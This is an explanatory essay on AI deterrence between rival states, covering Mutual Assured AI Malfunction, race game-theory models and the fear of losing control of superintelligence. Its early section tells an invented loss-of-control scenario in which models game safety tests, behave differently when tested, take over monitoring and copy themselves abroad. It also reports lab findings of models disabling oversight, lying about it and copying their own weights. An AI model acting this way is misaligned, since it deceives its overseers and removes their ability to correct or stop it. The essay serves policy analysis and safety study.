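# Shared fear of losing control as a foundation for AI deterrence

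## Two fears that could hold back a race to superintelligence

Superintelligence, often shortened to ASI, is artificial intelligence far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but the leading AI companies are working towards it. People who study war and diplomacy have begun to ask what a state might do with superintelligence and whether any state could control it. Within that work, AI deterrence studies how states might keep one another from rushing to build it. Much of this research concerns what a government would have to fear before it held back, and whether its rival would have to fear the same thing.

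In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) identify three dangers in a race between the United States and China. Two are familiar from older arms races, where the other side may get ahead or the contest may end in war. The new danger is that humans may lose control of the superintelligence they build.

### How a builder could lose control

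Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, including in situations they did not test. This is harder than giving a computer orders, because developers do not write a modern system's goals into it line by line. They train it by rewarding outputs that look right, and different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a small experiment that shows this. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, so nobody watching the training could have told whether the agent was learning to fetch the coin or to go to that place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

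If a much more capable system has a flaw of this kind, the result may be loss of control, in which no human can correct or stop the system and the harm reaches its builder and everyone else. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes two routes in its definition of loss of control. People may cede control passively, or AI systems may actively undermine the measures meant to control them. The active route matters most for a race because it could happen quickly and while the race is still on.

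Strategists worry most about an intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. Researchers today, by contrast, use AI to speed up their own work. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that AI systems in a recursion would have broad licence and minimal human oversight.

Suppose a company has ten thousand copies of its current model design the next one. The copies write the training code and run the experiments. They also write most of the safety tests, because no human team can keep up. An earlier round of training rewarded high scores on those tests and produced a model that aims for high scores, which from outside looked the same as aiming to behave safely. That model designs a successor that passes every test. The successor can tell tests from real work, behaves well in tests, and designs the next model.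 Five generations later, an engineer notices network traffic that nobody authorized and tries to halt the run. By then the same family of systems maintains the monitoring software and holds the passwords, and copies of it are running on rented machines in other countries. Nobody in the company meant any harm, and the systems need not be hostile. Rendall and colleagues put most weight on harm as a by-product, as when a system pursuing some other goal uses up resources that people need. The company's own government is as exposed to that harm as any other government.

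That story is invented, but researchers have observed several of its elements separately. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms in the laboratory and then made false statements about it. The report also says that in at least one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server. Rendall and colleagues add that the most advanced systems can now often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behavior.

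Experts disagree, some strongly, about whether the parts would ever combine on a catastrophic scale. Sceptics argue that AI will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch the dangerous behaviour in time. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, by 2043.

### Deterrence and self-restraint

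Deterrence means keeping a rival from acting by threatening harm that would outweigh what the rival would gain. That harm depends on someone deciding to inflict it, so the danger disappears if the party making the threat does. Under self-restraint, a state holds back because the act itself is dangerous to it, whatever its rivals threaten.

Nuclear weapons provide an example of each fear. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), neither side strikes first because the other would strike back. In *Self-assured destruction*, Robock and Toon (2012) gave a different reason not to strike: smoke from burning cities would darken and cool the earth, so the climate effects alone could make an attack by Russia or the United States suicidal. They estimated that even a war in which India and Pakistan each exploded 50 Hiroshima-size bombs over cities could push temperatures below those of the Little Ice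 Age. But such a danger restrains only people who believe in it and take it into account. In August 2026, in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, Robock, Xia and Mian were still arguing that governments should have to factor these consequences into their nuclear strategies.

Some writers use the word "deterrence" for both. The political scientist Joseph Nye, in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, lists threats of punishment, denial, entanglement and norms as ways of preventing harm. Elsewhere, he explains that two countries are entangled when they depend on each other so much that a successful attack would also seriously harm the attacker. For the attacker, that harm counts the same as harm from retaliation.

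It helps to distinguish the fear of sabotage by a rival from the fear of losing control of one's own superintelligence, because different things weaken them. Fear of sabotage depends on what a builder expects a rival to do, so the builder can guard its data centres better, hide them, or decide that the rival is bluffing. Fear of losing control would exist even without rivals, and better security does not reduce it. A convincing advance in alignment could quickly remove that fear, but the threat of sabotage would remain.

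### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for AI deterrence is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, proposed it in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect rivals to sabotage a state's bid for dominance, meaning a lasting ability to impose its will on all others, nuclear powers included. Their shorter TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* (2025), describes Washington threatening cyberattacks on Chinese data centres if Beijing was about to reach superintelligence first, and Beijing or Moscow responding similarly to an American attempt. Hendrycks and Khoja, defending the plan six months later, recommend a ladder of escalating steps and name the intelligence recursion as an activity that would clearly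 warrant disruption. If all goes well, states foresee the sabotage and do not make the bid, so sabotage is rarely used.

Despite the similar name, MAIM works differently from MAD. MAD prevents an attack by making retaliation certain, while MAIM relies on sabotaging an unfinished project before any attack has happened. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and they draw two conclusions from the difference. First, sabotage can deter even if the victim could never identify the saboteur, so MAIM does not depend on attribution as retaliation does. Second, MAIM need only hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they are better able to verify, whereas MAD has had to last for generations. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold also describes MAIM as replacing the retaliatory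 strike with preventive sabotage, though he worries that states cannot see enough of one another's AI projects.

### Two fears and one claim

Under MAIM, two incentives could lead a state to accept the risks of sabotaging a nuclear-armed rival or giving up its own project. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies them as the risks of advanced AI itself and the chance that an opponent gains a decisive advantage. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* derives both from the two possible outcomes for a state that builds superintelligence. The state will either keep control of it or lose control of it, and rivals have reason to fear both.

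One fear is that a rival will control a superintelligence, and the other is that nobody will. Only the second has to worry the builder about its own project, because the builder wants the control that its rival fears. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares the builder's predicament to that of several cities, each hurrying to haul a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies do the same, without knowing whether the horse holds treasure or enemy agents.

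The MAIM proposal draws on both fears, but some strategists argue that only the second, the fear of losing control, can deter rival states. In their view, rivals will hold back from building superintelligence only if each believes that an uncontrolled one would destroy everyone, including its builder.

"Only if" means that restraint requires the shared belief, but the belief might not be enough to produce restraint. The claim also leaves open whether the belief is true, since two governments could hold back over a danger that does not exist or race because they fail to see a real one.

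It still depends on many beliefs. We can call one state the builder and the other the rival, though in a real race each is both.

- The builder must believe that its own superintelligence could escape its control, and that the escape would destroy the builder along with everyone else.
- The rival must believe this of the builder's machine, and of any machine it might build itself.
- The builder must believe that the rival has this fear. If it does not, waiting looks like handing over the prize.
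- The rival must believe that the builder has it. If it does not, it will take any pause in the builder's programme for a trick.

Engineers can at least partly assess what a machine might do, but judging what another government believes about the machine falls to spies and diplomats, who have been wrong before. A builder that fears its own machine but is unsure whether its rival does too faces a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer joint restraint to a race but each restrains itself only if it expects the other to. The builder may also wonder whether the rival knows that the builder is afraid, and the rival may wonder whether the builder knows that it knows. Game theorists call a fact common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end.

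### Thin ice

Three quantities can describe most of what a state believes about such a race. An analogy from Katja Grace's 2023 essay for TIME illustrates them. A crowd is standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person considers sprinting, reasoning that Bob might sprint and would be less careful. If the ice breaks, they all fall in.

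The believed chance of control, written s, is the probability a state assigns to keeping its own superintelligence under control if it races. In the ice analogy, it is the sprinter's own estimate of the chance that the ice will hold. Bob may estimate a very different chance for his own sprint.

The cost of loss of control, C, is how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be relative to the value of winning safely. A C of 5 means that losing control is five times as bad as winning safely is good.

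The winner's advantage, W, is how much worse it is to lose the race safely than to win it. It runs from 0, where coming second is no worse because there is plenty for everybody, to 1, where the winner takes everything.

In an example without Bob, standing still is worth 0, the riches are worth 1, and C is 5. A sprinter who puts s at 0.9 expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, which is better than standing still, so they run. One who puts s at 0.8 expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so they stay put. The tipping point is s = 5/6, or about 0.83. Nobody has threatened the second sprinter, so their caution is purely self-restraint and depends only on s and C.

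W matters once Bob steps onto the ice. If W is close to 0, letting Bob go first does little harm, provided the ice holds. If W is close to 1, standing still while Bob runs means getting next to nothing if the ice holds and falling into the water with him if it breaks. The fear that a rival will control a superintelligence corresponds to a high W and a belief that the rival's machine would obey the rival. The fear that nobody will control it corresponds to a low s and a large C. Formal models of the race, including the one in Tan (2025), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, use variables similar to W, s and C.

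Nobody can measure s, and informed people's estimates of it vary widely. When Grace surveyed more than 550 AI researchers in 2022, nearly half of them gave at least a 10 per cent chance that high-level machine intelligence would have "extremely bad" effects, such as human extinction. That corresponds roughly to an s of 0.9 or less, although the question did not mention a race. With C at 5, a government would race if it estimated s at 0.9 but not if it estimated s at 0.8.

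## The case that restraint rests on shared fear

A government deciding whether to build superintelligence may fear losing control of it, but it also has a rival, and the usual argument for racing is that the rival might otherwise win dominance. People who think shared fear can stop a race accept that superintelligence could bring dominance, but they argue that it also endangers whoever wins the race.

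### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) make this argument at length in *The Manhattan Trap*. The title refers to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a similar programme to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human cognitive work.

Katzke and Futerman borrow two assumptions from the advocates of racing: that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage over every state without it, and that governments are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and put their own survival first. They don't argue for either assumption, but want to show people who hold both what follows from them.

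An ordinary lead in AI would not bring dominance, because if capabilities rose gradually, rivals could keep pace, or see the danger coming and interfere. Dominance would require a superintelligence that arrives in a sudden leap and can disable a nuclear power's means of retaliation. A state that built one would also have to avoid war, loss of control and a seizure of power at home.

The risk of war comes first, because a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. The builder avoids this danger only if its rivals do not understand what superintelligence means, do not know about the project, or expect to win themselves. The project would be hard to keep secret because of its power use, supply chains and researchers. The other two conditions undercut the case for racing. If rivals do not understand what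 superintelligence means, nobody is racing against the builder, and if they expect to win, the race is close and the builder has no lead that would give it time for safety work.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on the overall odds of losing control, but they argue that the assumed military advantage makes it both worse and more likely. It is worse because a machine that can overpower China's armed forces would also be a mortal danger to the United States if humans lost control of it. It is more likely because a sudden leap in capability, perhaps through an intelligence recursion, would leave engineers very little time to devise new controls, and the old ones might not work on a far stronger machine. Racing also pulls people and computers away from research on control.

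If the builder avoids war and keeps control of the AI, the few people who direct it will have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, which makes a coup far easier. An American project could therefore end liberal democracy in the United States, even if its purpose was to protect it from China.

Katzke and Futerman conclude: "The assumptions that make racing seem necessary are the very reasons it is unwise." The claim that losing control would be very bad is hard to reject, since it follows almost by definition from the decisive advantage that states are racing for. Rendall and colleagues argue, in the terms of international relations, that a state with such an advantage could replace anarchy among states with a hierarchy, but that if superintelligence escapes human control, "it might itself become the hierarch". The claim that losing control is likely is weaker. A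 fast leap leaves less time for alignment, but someone who expects a fast leap can still put s high if they think alignment is easy or expect AI systems to solve it at the same speed.

Danger alone does not stop a race, as Katzke and Futerman show with an example. In it, the United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build its own. It considers a Chinese superintelligence equally disastrous whether or not China keeps control, because a state that puts survival first cannot accept being at a rival's mercy. Building therefore carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster and waiting carries 20 per cent, so the United States builds despite its fear. If it thought the chance of China going ahead was 5 per cent, it would wait.

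### A trust dilemma

Advocates of racing often describe the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Agreements fail because each side would cheat even if it knew the other would keep its word.

Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does. In their illustration, joint restraint is worth 10 to each state and a joint race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one it leaves behind gets 0. Each state therefore does better to hold back if its rival holds back (10 against 2) and to race if its rival races (1 against 0). Joint restraint and a joint race are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither state gains by changing course alone.

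The gap between 10 and 1 also determines how much trust a state needs. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will also hold back. This is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could survive even if inspections were far from perfect. But they chose the 10 for illustration. Whether the real race has similar payoffs depends on how bad losing control would be compared with what a state could gain by racing.

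*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple way to calculate when a joint pause is stable. If both sides pause, each gets 0. A state that builds alone either wins or destroys everyone, so it does better to keep pausing if the expected loss from destruction exceeds the expected gain from winning. If destruction is nine times as bad as winning is good, the pause is stable once the risk of destruction exceeds 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent.

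That threshold does not depend on how bad losing would be, because a state cannot lose to a rival that has paused. Fear of a rival's victory therefore cannot turn this trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, though it does make a state quicker to race when it doubts its rival. A commenter on the essay questioned the nine-to-one ratio, arguing that leaders who expect superintelligence to save them from ageing and death might value winning much more highly.

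### The RAND model

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. They imagine two identical countries, one of which is certain to reach AGI first. Without knowing the other's choice, each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk.

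The first country to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If both move at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c.

If a country accelerates alone, its chance of coming first rises from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than c, but joint restraint becomes stable if c is larger.

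If A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 80 = 24. Two countries that keep to the baseline pace expect 60 each. If c is 10, a country that accelerates alone expects 74, so it accelerates. If c is 40, it would expect only 44, so it has no reason to accelerate. c does not have to exceed the whole first-mover advantage of 80 to deter a country, because accelerating raises its chance of getting that advantage by only 30 percentage points.

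Once a country's rival has accelerated, however, both bear c whether or not the country joins the race. With c at 40, joining brings 20 and staying out brings −4, so the difference is again 24. It would still be 24 if c were a million. In this model, shared fear can make an agreement worth keeping, but it can never give a country a reason to hold back alone.

Abraham and colleagues include loss of control, misuse of AI and war between great powers in c. The mathematics requires only that the harm reach both countries. The model therefore supports the view that fear of a shared catastrophe can sustain restraint, but that catastrophe need not be loss of control.

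In a second version, AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does both countries earn returns from ordinary progress in AI. Restraint is easier if the steady pace earns higher returns, and those returns count for more when AGI is likely to take longer. With c at 10 again, acceleration is 14 points ahead. If AGI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving each round, the steady pace has to earn only about 1.6 points more per round than acceleration to offset this. If the chance is one in two, it has to earn 14 points more.

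Both versions assume that the two countries see the same risks and rewards. Abraham and colleagues expect the incentives to favour acceleration until common knowledge of the danger lets countries coordinate. A later RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also finds that cumulative risks such as misalignment and misuse could create conditions for cooperation.

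### A model with four worlds

In the RAND model, a country cannot make the world any safer by holding back while its rival races. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows that one country's restraint could make the world safer even then. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

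The game has two players, a frontrunner state and a laggard state, and each can race or pause. A state that races and wins has a probability s of keeping control of its AI, and pausing raises s to 1. If the winner keeps control, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W. If the winner loses control, both states suffer harm C.

"Pause" has an unusual meaning here. A state that pauses still develops superintelligence, but more slowly and with no risk, and it can still win, so two states that pause are still racing each other.

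The frontrunner's chance of winning, if both make the same choice, follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

P_win = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Δ is the frontrunner's lead in capability. When Δ is 0, each side has an even chance of winning. The larger σ is, the less a lead affects who wins. Roussel and colleagues call σ technological uncertainty and describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but one side always wins in their formula, so σ works more like luck.

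A state that races while its rival pauses gains as much speed as if its capability had risen by 1 − s. In the model, this boost is B = (1 − s)/σ. The speed a state gains thus equals the risk it takes, which is a convenient assumption that has not been measured.

Comparing the payoffs from pausing and racing gives four thresholds for C. A state prefers to pause when C is above the threshold in the relevant cell. P_lose is the frontrunner's chance of losing, which equals 1 − P_win.

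| | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner | W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P_lose − 1 | sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × P_lose − 1 |
| Laggard | W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P_win − 1 | sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × P_win − 1 |

The thresholds mark out four "worlds":

- In Preemption, a joint race is the only stable outcome.
- In Trust, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable.
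- In Safe Harmony, both states pause.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

### The numbers at parity

Suppose the two states are level, the winner takes everything (W = 1), s is 0.85 for a state that races, and σ is 0.1. Then B = 0.15/0.1 = 1.5. A state that races against a pausing rival wins about 82 per cent of the time.

If the rival pauses, a state that also pauses has a 50 per cent chance of a safe win and no chance of catastrophe. If it races instead, its chance of a safe win rises by 19.5 percentage points, to about 69.5 per cent (0.82 × 0.85), but it creates a 12.3 per cent chance of catastrophe. Racing is therefore worthwhile only if C is below 19.5/12.3, or about 1.59.

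Pausing reduces the risk of catastrophe much less if the rival races. The risk is 15 per cent if both states race and 12.3 per cent if only the rival does, so a state that pauses lowers it by only 2.7 percentage points. Pausing also reduces its chance of a safe win from 42.5 per cent to 18.2 per cent, so the state will pause only if C is above about 8.86.

These are one state's expected payoffs at three values of C:

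| C | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Preemption |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Trust |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Safe Harmony |

A state races below 1.59 even if it is sure that its rival has paused, and it pauses above 8.86 even if it sees its rival racing. Between these values, each state wants to match the other, so two frightened governments may both pause or both race.

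Within that range, the more fearful a state is, the less it needs to trust its rival. At C = 2, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 79 per cent likely to pause too. That threshold falls to 20 per cent at C = 5 and about 3 per cent at C = 8. This may be the best argument for relying on shared fear, because governments that barely trust each other could still both hold back if they were frightened enough.

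Restraint depends, though, on both states being frightened. Roussel and colleagues treat C as an objective fact, the same for both states and known to each. They leave the case where governments hold different beliefs about C to future work. A state that believes C is 8 but thinks its rival believes it is 1 should expect the rival to race, so it will race too.

The 15 per cent risk is also a judgement rather than a survey result. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys in which the median forecast for human extinction is often around 5 per cent, and in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes was 31 per cent. If a breakthrough in alignment led a government to put the risk at 5 per cent, the lower threshold would rise from 1.59 to about 2.9.

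The threshold of 1.59 is also low in large part because each state that pauses gives up some speed but keeps an even chance of a safe victory later. A permanent ban would offer no victory. If governments valued a ban no more than coming second, C would have to exceed about 5.7 before they preferred the ban to racing alone.

### Leads, luck and the prize

The fourth world, Subversion, appears when one state is well ahead. If the frontrunner leads by 0.2 and everything else is unchanged, it has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both states make the same choice. Once C passes about 1.35, the frontrunner pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The laggard has little chance unless it races, so it keeps racing until C reaches about 3.56. Between those values, the frontrunner's pause gives the laggard a better chance of winning. Above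 3.56, both pause, and neither has to trust the other, because the frontrunner would pause in any case and the laggard knows it.

A smaller prize makes restraint easier. At parity, cutting W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds to about 0.81 and 5.9. If W is below about 0.39, the lower threshold falls below zero, and states can keep a joint pause even if an uncontrolled superintelligence would be no worse than total defeat. So in this model, rivals need a strong fear of losing control only if the winner gains a lot. That counts against the claim that only this fear could restrain them, though people who expect superintelligence to bring dominance put W close to 1.

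Luck matters even more. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to about 0.76 and 2.16, because speed then gives less of an advantage. A government that thinks victory depends on an unpredictable discovery has less reason to take risks for speed than one that thinks the side with the bigger data centre will win.

Each state chooses only once in this model, so it cannot pause for a year, see what its rival does and then decide again. It also cannot keep building but more carefully, an option Roussel and colleagues think might be rational in a narrow range. They expect a race with more than two states to leave less room for restraint.

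They also end the race as soon as somebody wins, though in reality the loser might carry on and lose control of its own AI. In a comment on *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, its author points out that this danger could make a joint pause the only stable outcome at high levels of risk. Other assumptions have the reverse effect, and Tan reaches the opposite conclusion with similar variables.

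Roussel and colleagues think governments are moving towards the values of C at which restraint is rational. They cite the open letters of 2023, polls in which most Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November. These are evidence of worry, but they do not show whether any government would put C at 1 or at 10.

### What frightened rivals could agree on

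If losing control would harm everyone, no state benefits when its rival builds an unsafe machine. Rendall and colleagues conclude that rivals have a reason to share solutions to alignment. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A government that shared alignment research would make its rival's project safer and signal that it did not want a race.

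Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, think shared fear should lead to an agreed halt to its development. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue that developers are not on course to solve alignment in time and that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable. They write that "any actor building ASI, anywhere on earth, would threaten everyone", so a cautious country gains little by stopping alone. They estimate that an American pause might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries a couple of years before somebody else did. They therefore want a halt that covers every country, led by the United States and China. Because neither trusts the other, each must be able to check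 that the other has stopped. They want the halt to come early because, once a dangerous system exists, running it could be enough to cause the harm.

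## The view that fear of a rival's dominance is enough

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's (2025) case for MAIM does not require governments to fear losing control of their own AI. A government may be sure that its engineers will keep control and still hold back because it expects other states to sabotage the project. An agreed halt would still be easiest to reach if Washington and Beijing each feared losing control.

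### A threat either way

Their argument starts from the position of the state that is behind. Suppose the United States is close to superintelligence and China is not. If the United States loses control of it, China is in danger along with everyone else. If the United States keeps control, it may be able to disarm China and dictate to it, with an advantage that Hendrycks and colleagues compare to that of the conquistadors over the Aztecs. Since China's survival is at risk in both cases, they expect China to disable the project without waiting to see which happens.

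Hendrycks and Khoja argue that waiting would be dangerous because a state with sole access to superintelligence could invent and field new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, so a defence against one superweapon would not help for long. Promises of peaceful use would not help either, they write, because Russia "would not take solace in American assurances."

China does not need to know how hard alignment is to have a reason to sabotage an American superintelligence project. An analyst in Beijing who thinks alignment is nearly solved will expect American dominance, and one who thinks it is hopeless will expect a disaster, but both can recommend sabotage. Delaney argues similarly in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a takeover by an American superintelligence would be no better for China than American dominance.

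Some arithmetic shows how far this goes. Let q be China's estimate of the chance that the Americans keep control. Let D be the harm that American dominance would do to China, on the same scale as C, where winning safely is worth 1. If the Americans finish their project, China expects a harm of:

qD + (1 − q)C

Let D be the harm to China if a rival's AI project leads to the rival's dominance, C the harm if the rival loses control of the AI, and q the probability that the rival keeps control. If D and C are both 5, China's expected harm is 5 whatever q is. D may well be smaller than C, because people can survive under a foreign power. If D is 3 and C is 5, the expected harm is 4 when q is 0.5 and 3.2 when q is 0.9. If sabotage is sure to work and its expected harm to China is 2.5, mostly from the risk of war, China should sabotage the project in both cases. It should do so even if q is 1, because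 the expected harm without sabotage would still be 3.

### What the builder has to believe

In this example, Washington could put its own s at 1 and still stop if it expected the sabotage. The argument depends on China being able to carry out the sabotage and see enough of the American project to time it, which Jason Ross Arnold doubts in AI Frontiers.

If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, fear of losing control is not the only thing that can restrain rivals. Beijing's fear of American dominance would hold Washington back, and vice versa, even if neither government worried about losing control of its own AI.

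On this view, deterrence still depends on beliefs, but on fewer of them. The builder only has to believe that its rival fears either losing control of AI or being dominated by the builder. *Against racing to AGI* warns that someone may be unaware of such a fear, as can happen in a nuclear crisis.

### The two fears compared

| | Fear of a rival's dominance | Fear of losing control |
|---|---|---|
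| Whom does it restrain? | The rival, if it expects sabotage | The state that holds it, and also the rival, if it expects sabotage |
| Does it restrain the state that holds it? | No, it gives that state a reason to race | Yes |
| What removes it? | A belief that the rival cannot get far ahead, or would not abuse its lead | A convincing solution to alignment |
| Do allies of the builder share it? | Much less than its adversaries do | Yes |

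Reassurance might weaken the fear of dominance, although Hendrycks and Khoja think states cannot trust one another not to use superintelligence. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They see two main obstacles. A promise made today would have to bind a far more powerful future government, which might see any penalty for breaking its word as trivial. Its leaders or their aims might also have changed.

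But an adversary may doubt that decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get it, or that Washington would use it to dominate other countries. An adversary that gave each of these a 50% chance, assuming the previous ones were true, would see a one-in-eight chance of being dominated. Patell and Guest argue that reassurance only needs to bring this fear below the level at which the adversary would start a war. However, a promise from Washington would not reduce the danger from an AI that Washington could not control.

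### When a project looks safer

Progress in alignment reduces the fear of losing control but increases the fear of a rival's dominance. As q rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example above, the harm that China expects from loss of control falls from 2.5 to 0.5, while the harm it expects from American dominance rises from 1.5 to 2.7. China's total expected harm still falls, because D is smaller than C. If its ruling party thought foreign domination worse than loss of control and put D at 6, the total would instead rise from 5.5 to 5.9.

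*Against racing to AGI* also observes in a footnote that learning that a takeover by misaligned AI is unrealistic may make catastrophic misuse more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja point out that even a builder's allies would have good reason to worry about an intelligence recursion, because a loss of control would threaten them too. Take an ally for which American dominance would be a minor harm, with D at 0.5. Its expected harm falls from 2.75 to 0.95 as q rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If interfering costs 2.5, the ally has a reason to interfere when q is 0.5 but not when it is 0.9. A breakthrough in alignment could therefore end the allies' opposition to the project and leave only America's adversaries opposed.

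Fear of a rival's dominance also complicates the proposal that rivals share their alignment research. A government that fears loss of control wants its rival's AI system to obey the rival, but one that fears dominance may not want this.

### Would sabotage cost the builder enough?

In the same month as the proposal, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter a rival. A rival that carried on and was attacked would lose about as much as it would by halting its project.

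Suppose a confident builder gets 1 if it finishes, 0 if it stops, and −K if it carries on and rivals sabotage the project, which happens with probability p. Carrying on is worth (1 − p) − pK on average, so it beats stopping whenever p is below 1/(1 + K). If K is 0, as the objection suggests, the builder should carry on unless sabotage is certain. If K is 0.25, the threat deters the builder only if the probability of sabotage is above 80 per cent, and if K is 1, above 50 per cent. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* includes this condition in its checklist for deterrence, which requires the threat to outweigh the potential net gains.

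Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 that a determined builder would face other losses besides the project. It would have to spend heavily to protect its data centres, leaving less for research. If it continued despite repeated warnings, its rivals would have ample proof of hostile intent and could justify harsher steps. They also think the threat can be useful even when it fails to stop a project. If rivals threaten projects that use the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, even a builder that will not stop may choose safer ones.

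This raises K above zero, but much of K is now the risk of war, which the saboteur also runs. A greater risk of war can therefore deter the saboteur as well as the builder. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. In the earlier example with q at 0.9, China would have no reason to sabotage the project if the harm to itself exceeded 3.2.

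A builder that ignores the threat will still not get superintelligence if the sabotage works, so the RAND objection suggests repeated attempts and attacks more than a victory for anyone. Rehman and colleagues worried about this kind of instability. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recalls their warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side searches the other's research for a moment of danger that is very hard to recognise. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would push rivals towards attack in any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. This is fair, but it defends MAIM only as the better of two dangerous situations.

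### Would governments see the danger in time?

A government will not risk war over a machine it does not take seriously. Wildeford and Delaney think states would need to be very confident that superintelligence brought a decisive advantage before they acted, and may not reach that confidence in time. Firing missiles at a data centre would be a drastic response to training an AI system, which is a normal business activity. Rendall and colleagues expect that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. They see a small benefit in this, since complacent governments are less likely to start preventive wars. They also allow that a state might risk nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's AI was clearly improving itself.

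Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks even when little is at stake. They say that many American national security analysts already understand the strategic argument, and that Chinese analysts are probably just as alert. This is good evidence that somebody in each government will be watching, but weaker evidence that a president or a party leader would order an attack. Delaney adds that spies can follow what a rival is building more easily than anyone can predict what an unprecedented technology will do.

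He turns the whole argument into three premises and gives each a probability:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
- If so, China will delay American AI development by at least six months through sabotage (about 60 per cent).
- If both hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

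Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 per cent. That is much lower than the prediction that states "will not sit by quietly" implies, but still far too high for either government to ignore. The figure reflects more than fear of dominance, because Delaney counts a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence among the reasons for the first premise. Without that reason, the 70 per cent would presumably be lower.

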